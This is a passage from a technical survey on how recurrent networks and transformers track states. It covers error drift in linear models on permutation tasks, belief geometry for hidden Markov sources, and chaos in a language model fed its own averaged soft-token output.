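4. A therefore leaves every difference between the six states unchanged, and so every combination δ of these differences. This means that F(c_g + δ) = c_g + δ.

If the hidden state is a tenth of the way from ABC to BAC, for example, it will still be a tenth of the way there after any number of double swaps. Errors in other directions may shrink, but they don't affect which order the hidden state represents. As in the sentiment networks, the states lie on a continuous set of fixed points.

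A nonlinear network can avoid this problem. The hand-built parity network with H = 4 contracts near both of its states and expands between them. A linear model cannot do this because its Jacobian is the same everywhere.

Chung and colleagues extend the theorem to models that represent one order by several hidden states, as long as the average hidden state differs between orders. This condition is unnecessary if the input sequence permutes a finite set of hidden states, because repeating the sequence enough times returns every hidden state to itself, and the same proof applies.

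### Drift and the time of failure

Trained models are rarely exact. Let η be the error that one pass through the input sequence adds along the directions between states. The linear update carries old errors forward unchanged, so after t passes the total is

e(t) = e(0) + η₀ + η₁ + … + ηₜ₋₁

If the added errors have a nonzero average η̄, the total grows in proportion to t. Let W be the matrix of output weights, and M the distance between the two closest states after applying W. The error reaches a fraction τ of this distance after about

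T ≈ τM / ‖Wη̄‖

passes. With M = 1, τ = ½ and an average error of 0.001, T is 500. If the errors were independent and averaged zero, they would take around 250,000 passes to add up to as much.

Chung and colleagues can't calculate η̄ for a trained model, so they can't use the formula to predict when that model will fail. They test the account through its other consequences.

### Training on 60 inputs and testing on 1,000

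They trained eleven linear models and two nonlinear ones on parity, addition modulo 6 and S₃. Training began with sequences of length 2 and moved to longer ones, up to length 60, whenever accuracy stayed at 95% or more for five epochs. The tests used 2,000 new sequences at each length from 100 to 1,000, in steps of 100. A model passed at a given length if its accuracy was at least 90%.

The table shows the longest length that the best of 81 runs passed, first with one layer and then with two. A dash means the model didn't complete the training lengths, and 60 means it passed no test longer than 60.

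| Model | Update | Parity | Addition modulo 6 | S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | linear | – / 60 | – / 60 | – / – |
| Mamba-3 | linear | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | – / 60 |
| Negative Mamba | linear | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Gated DeltaNet | linear | 1,000 / 1,000 | – / 100 | – / 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | linear | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
| Token-gated network | linear | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
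| State-gated network | nonlinear | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| tanh network | nonlinear | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

The most useful comparison is between the two gated networks. Both multiply the hidden state by a gate, but the gate can depend on the hidden state only in the state-gated network.

The dashes mark models that never learned the task even at short lengths, so they are not evidence of drift. Passing a test doesn't show that a model has an exact solution. Negative Mamba passed at length 100 with a single diagonal layer, although such a layer can't track S₃ at every length.

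On tasks other than parity, the only linear model to pass at length 1,000 was the two-layer token-gated network on S₃. This result was unreliable. Over three training runs with the same settings, the longest length the network passed averaged 467, with a standard deviation of 462. The nonlinear networks reached 1,000 every time. A second layer can correct errors in the signal it receives from the first, but it can't send the correction back, so errors in the first layer's state remain.

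Other nonlinear functions, including ReLU and taking the larger of two numbers, worked as well as tanh on S₃. Rescaling the whole hidden vector to a fixed length, which is also nonlinear, didn't work. Chung and colleagues suggest that rescaling fails because it treats nearly all directions alike, so it can't shrink the errors between states without also shrinking the distances between them.

### Spread and separation

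One experiment measured error correction directly by adding a small random error to the hidden state at step 20 of the S₃ task and tracking its size. In the tanh network, about 5 millionths of the error remained at step 1,000. In Negative Mamba, 47% remained at step 100, and the decay that shrinks errors in this model also shrinks the distances between states. In the one-layer token-gated network, the error was 400 billion times larger by step 500, the longest length this model passed. The network could still give the right answers because the distances between its states had also grown.

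The size of the errors therefore matters only relative to these distances. For each order, Chung and colleagues applied the output weights to the hidden states that should represent it, then averaged the results to find the group's center. Let R be the average distance of a hidden state from the center of its own group, and M the smallest distance between two centers. If q = R/M is below ½, a hidden state at the average distance is still closer to its own center than to any other.

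In both nonlinear networks, q stayed below ½ for all 1,500 steps of the test. In Negative Mamba and the token-gated network, it started below ½ and rose above it. Across 107 runs on S₃, the step at which q crossed ½ correlated strongly with the longest length the model passed (r = 0.87, both on logarithmic scales). The models usually kept working for some time after q crossed ½, and the median q at the longest passing length was 0.97. Thresholds of 1, 2 and 4 gave similar correlations.

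This correlation only moderately supports the drift account, because a model will confuse different orders when their hidden states overlap, whether or not drift caused the overlap. Computing q also requires running the model on long sequences with known answers, which would reveal the failure anyway.

The direction of the spread is more informative. At first, most of the spread in Negative Mamba and the token-gated network was in directions that don't separate the states. Near the length at which each model failed, the spread along the separating directions exceeded the rest, as the theorem would suggest. A six-state automaton describes these models' answers well up to that length, but it leaves out the growing spread that makes them fail.

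### Exact solutions leave nothing to correct

A linear model can track parity without correcting errors because its computation introduces none. The hidden state can be a single number that starts at 1. Each 1 in the input multiplies it by −1, and each 0 leaves it unchanged. Computers do this without rounding, so the sign is correct for inputs of any length. If something outside the computation shifted the state by 0.1, the error would stay that size at every later step.

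An inexact multiplier can still work for parity. If it is −0.999, the state shrinks to 37% of its size after 1,000 ones, but its sign is still right. With more states, the model has to rotate its hidden state by the right angle. For counting modulo 3, each 1 should turn the state by 120°. If the angle is wrong by 0.1°, the error reaches 60°, halfway to the next state, after 600 steps. For counting modulo 6, the halfway point is 30°, which the error reaches after only 300 steps. A real multiplier can turn the state only by exactly 0° or 180°, which may be why Negative Mamba passed parity at 1,000 while Mamba-3, which uses complex multipliers, stopped at 300. Chung and colleagues therefore call parity a weak test of error correction.

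Ebrahimi and Memisevic (2025), in *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks*, show that a linear model can learn parity easily. They removed b, gave each hidden unit fixed random multipliers, and trained only the output layer. With H units, two training examples are enough with probability 1 − 2⁻ᴴ, so 20 units would fail about once in a million tries. The best such networks were perfect on strings of length 400, but with an input-dependent b they did little better than chance.

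S₃ has an exact solution too. The hidden state can hold the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and each input's matrix rearranges them. Rearranging the numbers doesn't change their values, so no error appears.

Whether a practical architecture can do this depends on its matrices. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) extends an update that several recent language models use, and proves that a single layer can then track S₃ and all permutations of four objects. The solution uses exact reflections, which reverse the state along one direction. In the paper's implementation, a reflection is exact only when a sigmoid reaches 1, and LSTM counters have the same difficulty with their forget gates. If the sigmoid stops at 0.999, each reflection multiplies the state's component along that direction by −0.998 instead of −1, and after 500 repetitions only 37% of its size is left. Training can get close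 to exact reflections, however. *DeltaProduct* (2025) describes a trained model in which one part of a layer had learned to use reflections for all 24 permutations of four objects.

Some linear models also generalize much further than most of those in the table. Ebrahimi and Memisevic trained models without b on sequences of 2 to 10 inputs, and the version with unrestricted matrices was perfect at length 500 on addition modulo every number they tried, up to 50. A model that stored the sum as a single angle would need an average error below about 0.007° per step to match this. Ebrahimi and Memisevic rescaled the hidden state during testing to keep it from exploding or vanishing, but rescaling doesn't correct errors between states. *On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models* (2024) reports that another linear model, trained on sequences of up to 90 inputs,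 was perfect up to length 600 on two tasks, one where order matters and one where it doesn't.

These results show that linear models needn't fail within a few hundred steps. They don't contradict the theorem, which puts no lower limit on the errors that a trained model makes. With unrestricted matrices, though, a single layer with 256 hidden numbers and inputs of the same size needs about 17 million parameters.

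Ebrahimi and Memisevic's model was also perfect on random state machines with up to 50 states, but this is weaker evidence because the same input can send two different states of these machines to the same next state. With 25 states, a given pair merges this way after about 25 random inputs on average. A linear map can merge two hidden states exactly, which erases any error along the line between them. The theorem covers only sequences of inputs that keep all the states distinct.

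In the same experiments, nonlinear networks had trouble with larger tasks. On addition modulo 25, an LSTM was perfect at the training lengths but no better than chance at length 500. A nonlinear update makes error correction possible, but the network still has to learn it, as van Rossem and Saxe's parity network did when it merged its hidden states.

### Hidden states that training never reached

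In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) propose another explanation for failures on long inputs, which they call the unexplored states hypothesis. If every training sequence starts from a hidden state of zero and ends after 2,048 tokens, the model learns to use only the hidden states that arise within 2,048 steps. Longer inputs may lead to hidden states it never learned to use.

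In a 130-million-parameter Mamba-2 model, the standard deviation of the hidden state's values nearly doubled between tokens 2,048 and 8,192. Models also generalized worse when they trained for longer or on shorter sequences, which fits the idea that they overfit to a limited set of hidden states.

The remedy is to start some training sequences from a hidden state other than zero. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tried several kinds on Mamba-2 models that had already finished their normal training:

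- Random noise helped the model with 370 million parameters slightly, but not the larger ones.
- Noise with the same mean and variance as real final states helped the models with 370 million and 780 million parameters, but not the one with 1.3 billion.
- The final state of an unrelated sequence worked for every size. They call this state passing.
- The final state of the preceding piece of the same text worked about as well.

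For the last two, 100 training steps, about 0.02% of the original training, were enough to generalize to texts of 32,000 tokens. After 500 steps of state passing, models trained on sequences of 2,000 tokens generalized to 128,000. Unrelated sequences worked as well as continuous text, so the benefit seems to come from realistic hidden states rather than from learning long-range connections.

A model could also keep its predictions stable by ignoring all but the most recent tokens, so Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested tasks that require older information. After fine-tuning with the matched noise, the model with 780 million parameters could always find a five-digit number in a text of 256,000 tokens. Copying improved less. For a model trained to copy strings of 50 to 100 characters, state passing raised accuracy on 300-character strings from 27% to 47%.

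### Lost answers and unfamiliar ones

The unexplored states hypothesis applies when the hidden state still contains the answer but the model hasn't learned to use it, which more training can fix. Drift can remove the answer from the hidden state, because once the hidden states for ABC and BAC overlap completely, no output function can tell them apart. Training a new output layer on hidden states from long sequences would help show which has happened in a given model.

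For ordinary text, drift is probably the smaller problem. Predicting the next word rarely depends on an exact state that every earlier token has changed, so a model can let old errors fade along with old information. A permutation tracker, however, has to retain the effect of every input. An exact tracker would visit the same six hidden states at every length, so only drift can take a tracker to unexplored ones.

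State passing would expose a permutation tracker to these drifted states during training. A tanh network could learn to correct them, but a linear one could at best learn to drift more slowly. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested state passing on language tasks and copying, not on permutations. Neither account applies to one-layer Mamba's failure on parity, which the model can't represent at all.

### From permutations to language models

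State tracking can also be learned from next-token prediction. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), Siems, Grazzi and colleagues turned permutations of five variables into Python sessions, with print statements that occasionally reveal part of the current state. They trained a DeltaNet with 280 million parameters on sessions of up to 64 commands. It stayed accurate on longer sessions in all five training runs when its eigenvalues could range from −1 to 1, but didn't learn the task reliably when they could range only from 0 to 1. A single component, called a head, did the tracking. Restricting that head to non-negative eigenvalues ruined the predictions, while restricting any other head in the same layer made no difference.

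The print statements make this task easier than the one in the theorem. If a print statement revealed the whole state, a linear model could overwrite its hidden state and erase all its accumulated error. Real code is harder in another way. Programs may branch on conditions that the model can't observe, and the model then has to track probabilities instead of a single state.

So far, better state tracking has brought little clear benefit for language modeling. The extended update in *Complex KDA* performed about as well as the original in models with 1.3 billion parameters. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters, in which three quarters of the layers are linear recurrent layers that allow negative eigenvalues and the rest use attention. The model matched a similar transformer on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after 49% fewer training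 tokens. On a benchmark with inputs of 64,000 tokens, it scored 76.9 and the transformer scored 70.9 when both used the same method for handling long inputs. These gains could come from any part of the hybrid design, so they aren't evidence that the model tracks states over long inputs.

The drift analysis doesn't apply to attention layers, which look back at earlier tokens instead of updating a single hidden state. They also have trouble tracking state. In the tests by Chung and colleagues, a transformer learned parity and addition modulo 6 only up to the training length, and never learned S₃. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026), Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues found that transformers need far more data than recurrent networks and tend to learn a separate solution for each length.

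A nonlinear recurrence, such as the one *M²RNN* (2026) proposes for language models, could correct errors directly, but it gives up the exact parallel computation that makes linear models fast. Language models can also write down intermediate results. For addition modulo 5 with up to 20 numbers, Ebrahimi and colleagues found that a transformer needed about 2 million examples to learn to output the running total as it read each number, but only 1,700 to learn to write out all the totals afterwards. Writing a total down also rounds it to one of five symbols. If a linear model wrote out its state and then read it back, small errors in the hidden state would no longer accumulate, although a single wrong symbol would still make everything after it wrong.

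## Networks trained on hidden Markov sources

Unlike parity, counting and permutation tasks, which have one right answer at every step, most sequences that networks learn to predict, including text, can continue in several ways. The best a network can do is give each continuation the right probability. Hidden Markov models are simple random sources of such sequences. Researchers know the states of these models exactly, so they can check whether a network trained on a model's output has the same states.

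### States and beliefs

A hidden Markov model has a finite number of states and moves between them at random, emitting a symbol at each step. An observer sees the symbols but not the states. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a source that cycles through three states. The first always emits 0, the second always emits 1, and the third emits either with equal probability.

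The observer's belief is the probability of each hidden state, given the symbols so far. At the start, each state has probability 1/3. If the first symbol is 1, it came from the second state (probability 1/3) or the third (1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6). The first case is twice as likely, so the source is now in the third state with probability 2/3 or the first with probability 1/3. If a 0 follows, it came from the third state (2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3) or the first (1/3 × 1 = 1/3), so the source is now equally likely to be in the first or second state. After the next symbol, the observer knows the state exactly. Only seven beliefs can occur, so a seven-state automaton can predict this source as well as possible.

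In general, let Tᵢⱼ(x) be the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j. When x arrives, the belief η changes to

ηⱼ′ = Σᵢ ηᵢTᵢⱼ(x) / Σᵢₖ ηᵢTᵢₖ(x)

Another source, Mess3, also has three states, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter of its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

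| Symbols so far | State A | State B | State C | Next symbol is A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.674 |
| AA | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.756 |
| AAA | 0.988 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.765 |
| AB | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 | 0.348 |
| AAB | 0.540 | 0.423 | 0.037 | 0.469 |

Take the step from A to AA. The source may have moved since the first symbol, so the probability of state A first falls from 0.85 to 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.7725. Seeing another A then raises it to

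0.7725 × 0.85 / (0.7725 × 0.85 + 0.2275 × 0.075) = 0.975

Each further A raises the belief by a smaller amount, and the belief approaches a limit without reaching it. Runs of A's of different lengths therefore require different probabilities for the next symbol. A finite automaton can make only finitely many different predictions, so none predicts Mess3 exactly, even though a three-state machine generates it.

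Mess3 is typical in that an observer can hold uncountably many different beliefs about its state. David Blackwell showed in the 1950s that the observer's beliefs are finite or countable in number only in special cases, as *Optimality and Complexity in Measured Quantum-State Stochastic Processes* (2022) explains. The cycling source is one of these special cases, because its current state and the symbol it emits together determine its next state.

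We can draw a belief about three hidden states as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. In Mess3, each symbol's update maps the whole triangle into a smaller region toward that symbol's corner. That region contains three smaller ones, one for each possible previous symbol, and so on, which produces a fractal. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021) point out in *Divergent Predictive States* that such updates contract, so an error in the belief fades. A network that follows these updates needs neither chaos nor a neutral direction to have infinitely many states with different predictions.

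Finitely many classes can be enough even when an observer can hold infinitely many beliefs. Jurgens and Crutchfield describe a two-state source whose observer moves through a fractal set of beliefs, all of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol. The output is a series of fair coin flips, so one class is enough. In Mess3, by contrast, different beliefs always give different predictions, so no two can share a class.

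Finite machines can still approximate Mess3 well. For example, a nine-state machine could remember only the last two symbols. After a long run of A's and then two B's, it would predict another B with probability 0.756, when the correct probability is 0.691. Marzen and Crutchfield (2017), in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions*, calculated that if we divide the triangle into small cells, the number of cells needed to reduce the loss of predictive information to d grows no faster than (1/d)ᴰ, where D is the fractal dimension of the beliefs. Two of their examples have dimensions of about 1.8 and 1.9, so reducing the loss tenfold takes up to about 60 or 80 times as many states. Because the updates contract, the approximation doesn't get worse on longer sequences, whereas a drifting counter does.

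### Beliefs in the activations of trained networks

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3 to predict the next symbol from up to ten earlier ones. A transformer keeps a vector for each position in the text, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. The researchers fitted a linear regression from these 64-dimensional vectors to the correct beliefs, and found a plane in which the points formed the predicted fractal.

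Regression can find patterns by chance in so many dimensions, so they ran several controls. The fractal appeared gradually during training, and it remained when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they assigned the beliefs to the wrong inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the middle of the triangle. The experiment can show the fractal only to a limited depth, because there are only 88,572 strings of one to ten symbols.

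In Mess3, the next-symbol probabilities determine the belief, so a network that represented only those probabilities would look the same as one that represented beliefs. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second source, which emits two random bits and then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match. It has 36 beliefs, many of which give identical predictions for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). No single layer represented the beliefs well, but all the layers together did. Although the network was trained only to predict the next symbol, it kept distinctions that affect only the predictions of later symbols.

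Belief geometry also partly answers Kolen's objection to grouping nearby hidden states. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) notes that contexts with nearby beliefs lead to similar predictions about the whole future. Grouping nearby beliefs therefore loses some accuracy but doesn't make predictions fail suddenly.

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, found the same geometry in LSTMs, GRUs and simple recurrent networks as well as transformers. One of their sources is a simulated quantum bit that emits four symbols. Any hidden Markov model that generates this source needs infinitely many states, but an observer can predict it by updating a point in a flat disk. Trained networks represented this disk, but randomly initialized ones did not. The networks involve no quantum physics, since a point in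 a disk is only a pair of real numbers.

A good linear fit doesn't show how a network computes the beliefs or whether it uses them. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that attention heads compute a partial, parallel version of the belief update. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether six open language models use the beliefs. They gave the models 20,000 symbols from each of 40 hidden Markov sources, with no further training, and could read the beliefs from the activations with R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When they replaced the belief at the last ten positions with a different one in the last third of the layers, the predictions moved toward those of the inserted belief. Inserting an arbitrary belief did not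 have this effect.

These high scores partly reflect the method. For most of the representative sources, Balcells and colleagues could also recover beliefs surprisingly well from the activations when each symbol in the sequence depended on at most the one before it. The models also predicted less well than the geometry suggests. For a typical source, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as an observer who uses only the last three to five symbols. Based on accuracy alone, one could reasonably describe this model as a small table of recent symbols.

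### Random switching around a closed orbit

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained simple ReLU networks to generate, rather than predict, sequences with the same statistics as those of a hidden Markov model. The networks' only input is fresh random numbers at every step. The network's hidden state determines the probabilities of three output symbols, and a random draw picks one.

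The simplest source has two states and switches between them with probability 0.05 at each step. One state nearly always emits the first symbol and the other nearly always emits the third. When Torre and colleagues turned the noise off, the trained network settled to a single fixed point from every starting state they tried. They found no separate attractors for the two states that noise could push the network between. With the noise on, the hidden state moved around a closed orbit, always in the same direction. It moved slowly through two regions on opposite sides of the orbit, one for each common symbol, and quickly between them.

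They traced the switching to two groups of three units, which they call kick neurons, and two larger populations that accumulate noise. A switch happens in these steps:

1. In a slow region, one of the larger populations dominates. It excites itself and inhibits the other, while the kick neurons stay silent because their inputs are well below zero.
2. Noise builds up and moves the hidden state toward the edge of the region, where the inputs to one group of kick neurons are close to zero.
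3. A further random push takes these units above zero. They excite one another and inhibit the opposite group, which drives the state out of the region.
4. The state crosses to the other slow region almost deterministically, and the same process starts there with the other group.

Two kinds of experiment support this account. In the first, Torre and colleagues started 30 copies of a network from the same hidden state and gave each its own noise. Copies that started in a slow region spread out, and some left while others stayed. Copies that started midway through a crossing stayed close together. In the second, silencing the kick neurons trapped the network in its current region, and so did removing the noise that reaches them through the larger populations. Doubling either one made the state overshoot the opposite region. The same manipulations on other units left the switching intact. This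 is strong evidence that the few kick neurons start the switches in the two-state network.

Their description of how noise strength affects the orbit seems less reliable. They report that the orbit's radius grows linearly with the variance of the noise. But the update as they write it has no constant terms, so multiplying the noise by some factor multiplies every hidden state by the same factor. The radius should therefore grow linearly with the standard deviation, and the timing of the switches shouldn't depend on the strength of the noise.

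In this network, a switch is more likely near the edge of a slow region than elsewhere in it, so a two-state diagram with a fixed switching probability of 0.05 on each arrow would be inaccurate. Torre and colleagues describe the switching as quasi-periodic, while the source has no period, since its chance of switching at each step is the same however long ago it last switched. Several of their tests, such as how often each symbol follows each other symbol, depend mostly on the average time between switches and would not reveal this difference. Their comparison of whole sequences could reveal it, and on that test the networks came close to the source.

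Networks trained on chains of three, four and five hidden states, in which the intermediate states emit a mixture of the first and third symbols, still had only two slow regions. They produced the intermediate probabilities through the angle between the output weights and the orbit. Clustering the network's hidden states would therefore be a poor way to find out that the source has five states. For sources in which three or four states form a richer pattern, the networks developed several orbits, each linking a pair of slow regions by the same mechanism.

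### Testing a four-state description of transformers

Knowing the source also lets researchers grade an extracted description against it. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026; first posted in May and later redesigned) did this for small two-layer transformers. Its main sources all have four hidden states, six symbols and the same transition probabilities, and differ only in how clearly a symbol indicates the hidden state. In the easy version, three of the states each emit a characteristic symbol at least 72% of the time. In the hard version, every state emits every symbol between 13% and 25% of the time.

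X trained five networks on each version, sorted their activations into four clusters and used the true labels to match the clusters to the hidden states. On new sequences, X then counted how often the network moved from each cluster to each other one and compared these frequencies with the source's real transition probabilities. The first four rows below give the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is zero for a perfect match.

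| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained transformer | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Trained, cluster labels shuffled | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Trained, with sparse autoencoder | 0.117 | 0.258 | 0.416 |
| Extra effect of swapping in a different cluster | 0.227 | 0.072 | 0.002 |

In the easy version, the clusters recovered the transitions fairly well, but they did almost as well in an untrained transformer. The latest symbols usually reveal the hidden state in this version, and even random weights preserve information about those symbols. Training clearly improved the match only in the medium version.

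The last row comes from an intervention in which X replaced an activation with one from another sequence and compared how much the prediction changed when the two belonged to the same cluster and when they did not. In the easy and medium versions, an activation from a different cluster changed the prediction far more, so the clusters capture something that the network uses. X also replaced activations with cluster centers. In the easy and medium versions, the center of the right cluster brought the output closer to the symbol probabilities of the matching hidden state, while the center of a wrong cluster did not. In the hard version, right and wrong centers had nearly the same effect.

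Even in the easy version, the clusters only approximate a four-state machine. In an exact one, the current cluster would contain everything useful for predicting the next, but knowing the previous cluster as well improved the predictions slightly. Even a perfect predictor should not be expected to match the source's transitions. An ideal observer's best guess at the hidden state is right only 56% of the time in the easy version and 38% in the hard one, and a series of such guesses has different transition probabilities from the states themselves.

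X interprets the failure in the hard version as a sign of a smoother representation without four reusable regions. A simpler explanation is that training stopped before the networks learned to track the source. It stopped once a network's loss was within 0.02 nats per symbol of the ideal observer's (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of information). The published probabilities imply that even a predictor that knew the hidden state for certain would do only about 0.019 nats better than one that always predicted the overall symbol frequencies. The hard networks ended an average of 0.019 nats above the ideal loss, a level they could have reached while almost ignoring the context. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how a network that does track a hard source represents it.

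The sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses each activation as a combination of a few features from a larger set, made almost no difference in the easy version and worsened the match in the other two. X tested only one small autoencoder with fixed settings, so this is weak evidence about the method in general. But it does show that making a representation sparse doesn't always reveal a source's states, even when the source has only a few.

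### Discrete sources, outputs and mechanisms

A source, a network's outputs and its internal mechanism can each be discrete or continuous, and knowing one doesn't settle the others.

| Network | Hidden states in the source | Output | What the hidden state or activations do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity network | 2 | yes or no | merge into a finite machine |
| Torre and colleagues, two-state source | 2 | a symbol drawn at random | circle between 2 slow regions |
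| Torre and colleagues, five-state chain | 5 | a symbol drawn at random | circle between 2 slow regions |
| Shai and colleagues, Mess3 | 3 | probabilities of 3 symbols | form a fractal set of beliefs |
| Riechers and colleagues, quantum bit | no finite number | probabilities of 4 symbols | move within a flat disk |

The networks that imitate a source and those that predict one are continuous for different reasons. A generator needs only the source's own states and a supply of random numbers, so two attracting regions with a fixed chance of switching could have reproduced the two-state source, but training produced an orbit instead. An exact predictor of Mess3 could not use a finite set of regions, because it must represent its uncertainty about the hidden state, which takes infinitely many distinct beliefs.

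Discrete outputs are especially poor evidence of a discrete mechanism, because they are often created only at the last step, when a letter is drawn at random or the most likely one is chosen. An ideal Mess3 predictor assigns the next letter a 0.674 probability of being A after the context A, and 0.756 after AA. Distinguishing the two contexts from randomly drawn letters would take a few hundred draws from each. If the predictor output only the most likely letter, it would produce A in both contexts, and repeating the test would not reveal the difference.

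## A language model fed its own averaged output

At each step of writing text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the text, which becomes its next input. If two runs compute slightly different probabilities, they usually still pick the same token, so the difference doesn't reach the next input.

In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) removed the step in which the model picks a token and instead fed back an average of all the tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Small differences can then persist from step to step, and at some settings they grow. A recent inference method called Soft Thinking also feeds back averages of this kind while a model reasons, so the setup isn't purely artificial.

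### The soft-token loop

A language model represents each token by a vector called its embedding. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which Jones studied in most detail, has 151,936 tokens, and each embedding has 896 numbers. The model reads a fixed prompt, in which a system message tells it that it is talking with another AI and the user says "Hello!". One extra vector x follows the prompt, and the loop updates x like this:

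1. The model computes a score for every possible next token.
2. A softmax function turns the scores, divided by the temperature T, into probabilities p.
3. The loop averages all the embeddings, weighted by p. The result is the soft token.
4. The soft token replaces x, and the model reads the same prompt again.

With eₜ for the embedding of token t, the update map is

F(x) = Σₜ pₜ(x) eₜ

If "it" has probability 0.6 and "there" has 0.4, the next input lies between their embeddings and matches neither token. Since the prompt never changes and the new vector replaces the old one, x is the entire hidden state. The loop is therefore a recurrent network without input, like Kolen's three-unit network, except that its weights come from training on text.

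Jones varied the temperature and steered the model by adding a fixed vector to its activations in a middle layer. The main steering vector is the difference between the model's average activations on eight philosophical sentences and on eight neutral ones. In the scans, its length was at most 12% of the typical length of an activation vector.

As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, and the loop becomes greedy decoding in which the model sees only the previous token. Apart from exact ties, the loop then has at most 151,936 states, one for each token, so it is a finite automaton and must eventually repeat. At higher temperatures, the state can vary continuously.

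### Why chaos needs competing tokens

The derivative of the update map shows how the loop treats small differences:

DF(x) = (1/T) · Σₚ · J(x)

J is the Jacobian of the transformer's final hidden state with respect to its input x. Σₚ is the covariance of the token embeddings under the probabilities p. (In models with separate input and output embeddings, it is the cross-covariance of the two.) A change in x changes the final hidden state through J, and this shifts probability from some tokens to others. The average embedding changes a lot if much of the probability shifts between tokens with very different embeddings.

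With only two tokens, whose embeddings are one unit apart, the covariance is p(1 − p). The factor Σₚ/T is then:

| Temperature | Equal scores | Scores 1 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

At high temperature, the factor 1/T makes the derivative small whatever the probabilities are. Jones proved that above some temperature the map shrinks the distance between any two states, so the loop has a single fixed point that attracts every state. The proof assumes the worst case at every step, so the temperature it gives for the small Qwen model is 2,700 or more. In long runs without steering, the highest temperature at which chaos appeared was about 1.9.

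As the temperature T falls, the covariance shrinks faster than 1/T grows, unless two tokens have nearly equal scores. Chaos is therefore impossible at low temperature on any set of states where the highest-scoring token always stays clearly ahead.

Competition between tokens can't produce cycles or chaos without the transformer. If the model has a single set of embeddings and the transformer simply passes x through to the output, every step lowers an energy function, which rules out both.

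To see what steering changes, Jones split the growth of small differences into a part from the transformer and a part from the final softmax and averaging. In chaotic runs, the softmax and averaging part was about 13 times larger per step than in nearly unsteered runs at the same temperature, while the transformer part hardly differed. Applying a similar push only to the token scores also produced chaos, though at fewer settings. Steering in this model therefore seems to cause chaos mostly by making more tokens compete.

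### How Jones identified chaos

For each combination of temperature and steering strength, Jones discarded the first 300 steps and measured the next 300. A copy of the loop started 0.000001 away from the original, and after every step the program moved it back to that distance. Jones estimated the largest Lyapunov exponent from the average growth in distance between these corrections. He counted a run as chaotic if the exponent was above 0.001 and the state didn't repeat with a period of 32 steps or fewer.

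In a run this short, a long transient can look like chaos. Jones therefore took 192 settings that had looked chaotic from each of two scans and continued them for 100,000 steps. In one scan 176 of the 192 had still not settled into a cycle by the end, and in the other scan 143 had not. The rest settled after 600 to 97,500 steps. This is strong numerical evidence of chaos at most of these settings, but nobody has proved that the loop is chaotic.

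The proofs for three of the periodic orbits cover the full transformer and use interval arithmetic, which accounts for every possible rounding error. Two of these orbits exist at identical settings. One produces "is it" repeatedly and the other produces "The existence" in paragraph after paragraph, so the text depends on where the loop starts.

The study covers 15 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2 and Llama-3 families plus one mixture-of-experts model. Changing only the temperature produced chaos in 11 of the 14 dense models. With steering, 20.8% of the settings tested for Llama-3.3-70B were chaotic, but only six of 1,024 settings were confirmed as chaotic for Qwen2.5-72B.

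Random vectors of the same length produced at least as much chaos as the steering vector, so its philosophical content isn't important. Every prompt tested on the small model also led to chaos at some settings, even when the prompt was a single random vector. This raises the question of whether the chaos comes from the trained model or from the feedback loop built around it.

In *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) describes a case of confusing properties of the model with properties of the construction it runs in. Vera Zúñiga arranged tokens in a ring and repeatedly replaced each one using the model's predictions from the neighboring tokens. The Lyapunov exponent depended on neighborhood size in the same way in all 19 models, so this dependence came from the ring. However, the exponent also changed sign at a reproducible point in training, which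 must come from the model. Vera Zúñiga recommends changing the model while keeping the construction fixed, and vice versa.

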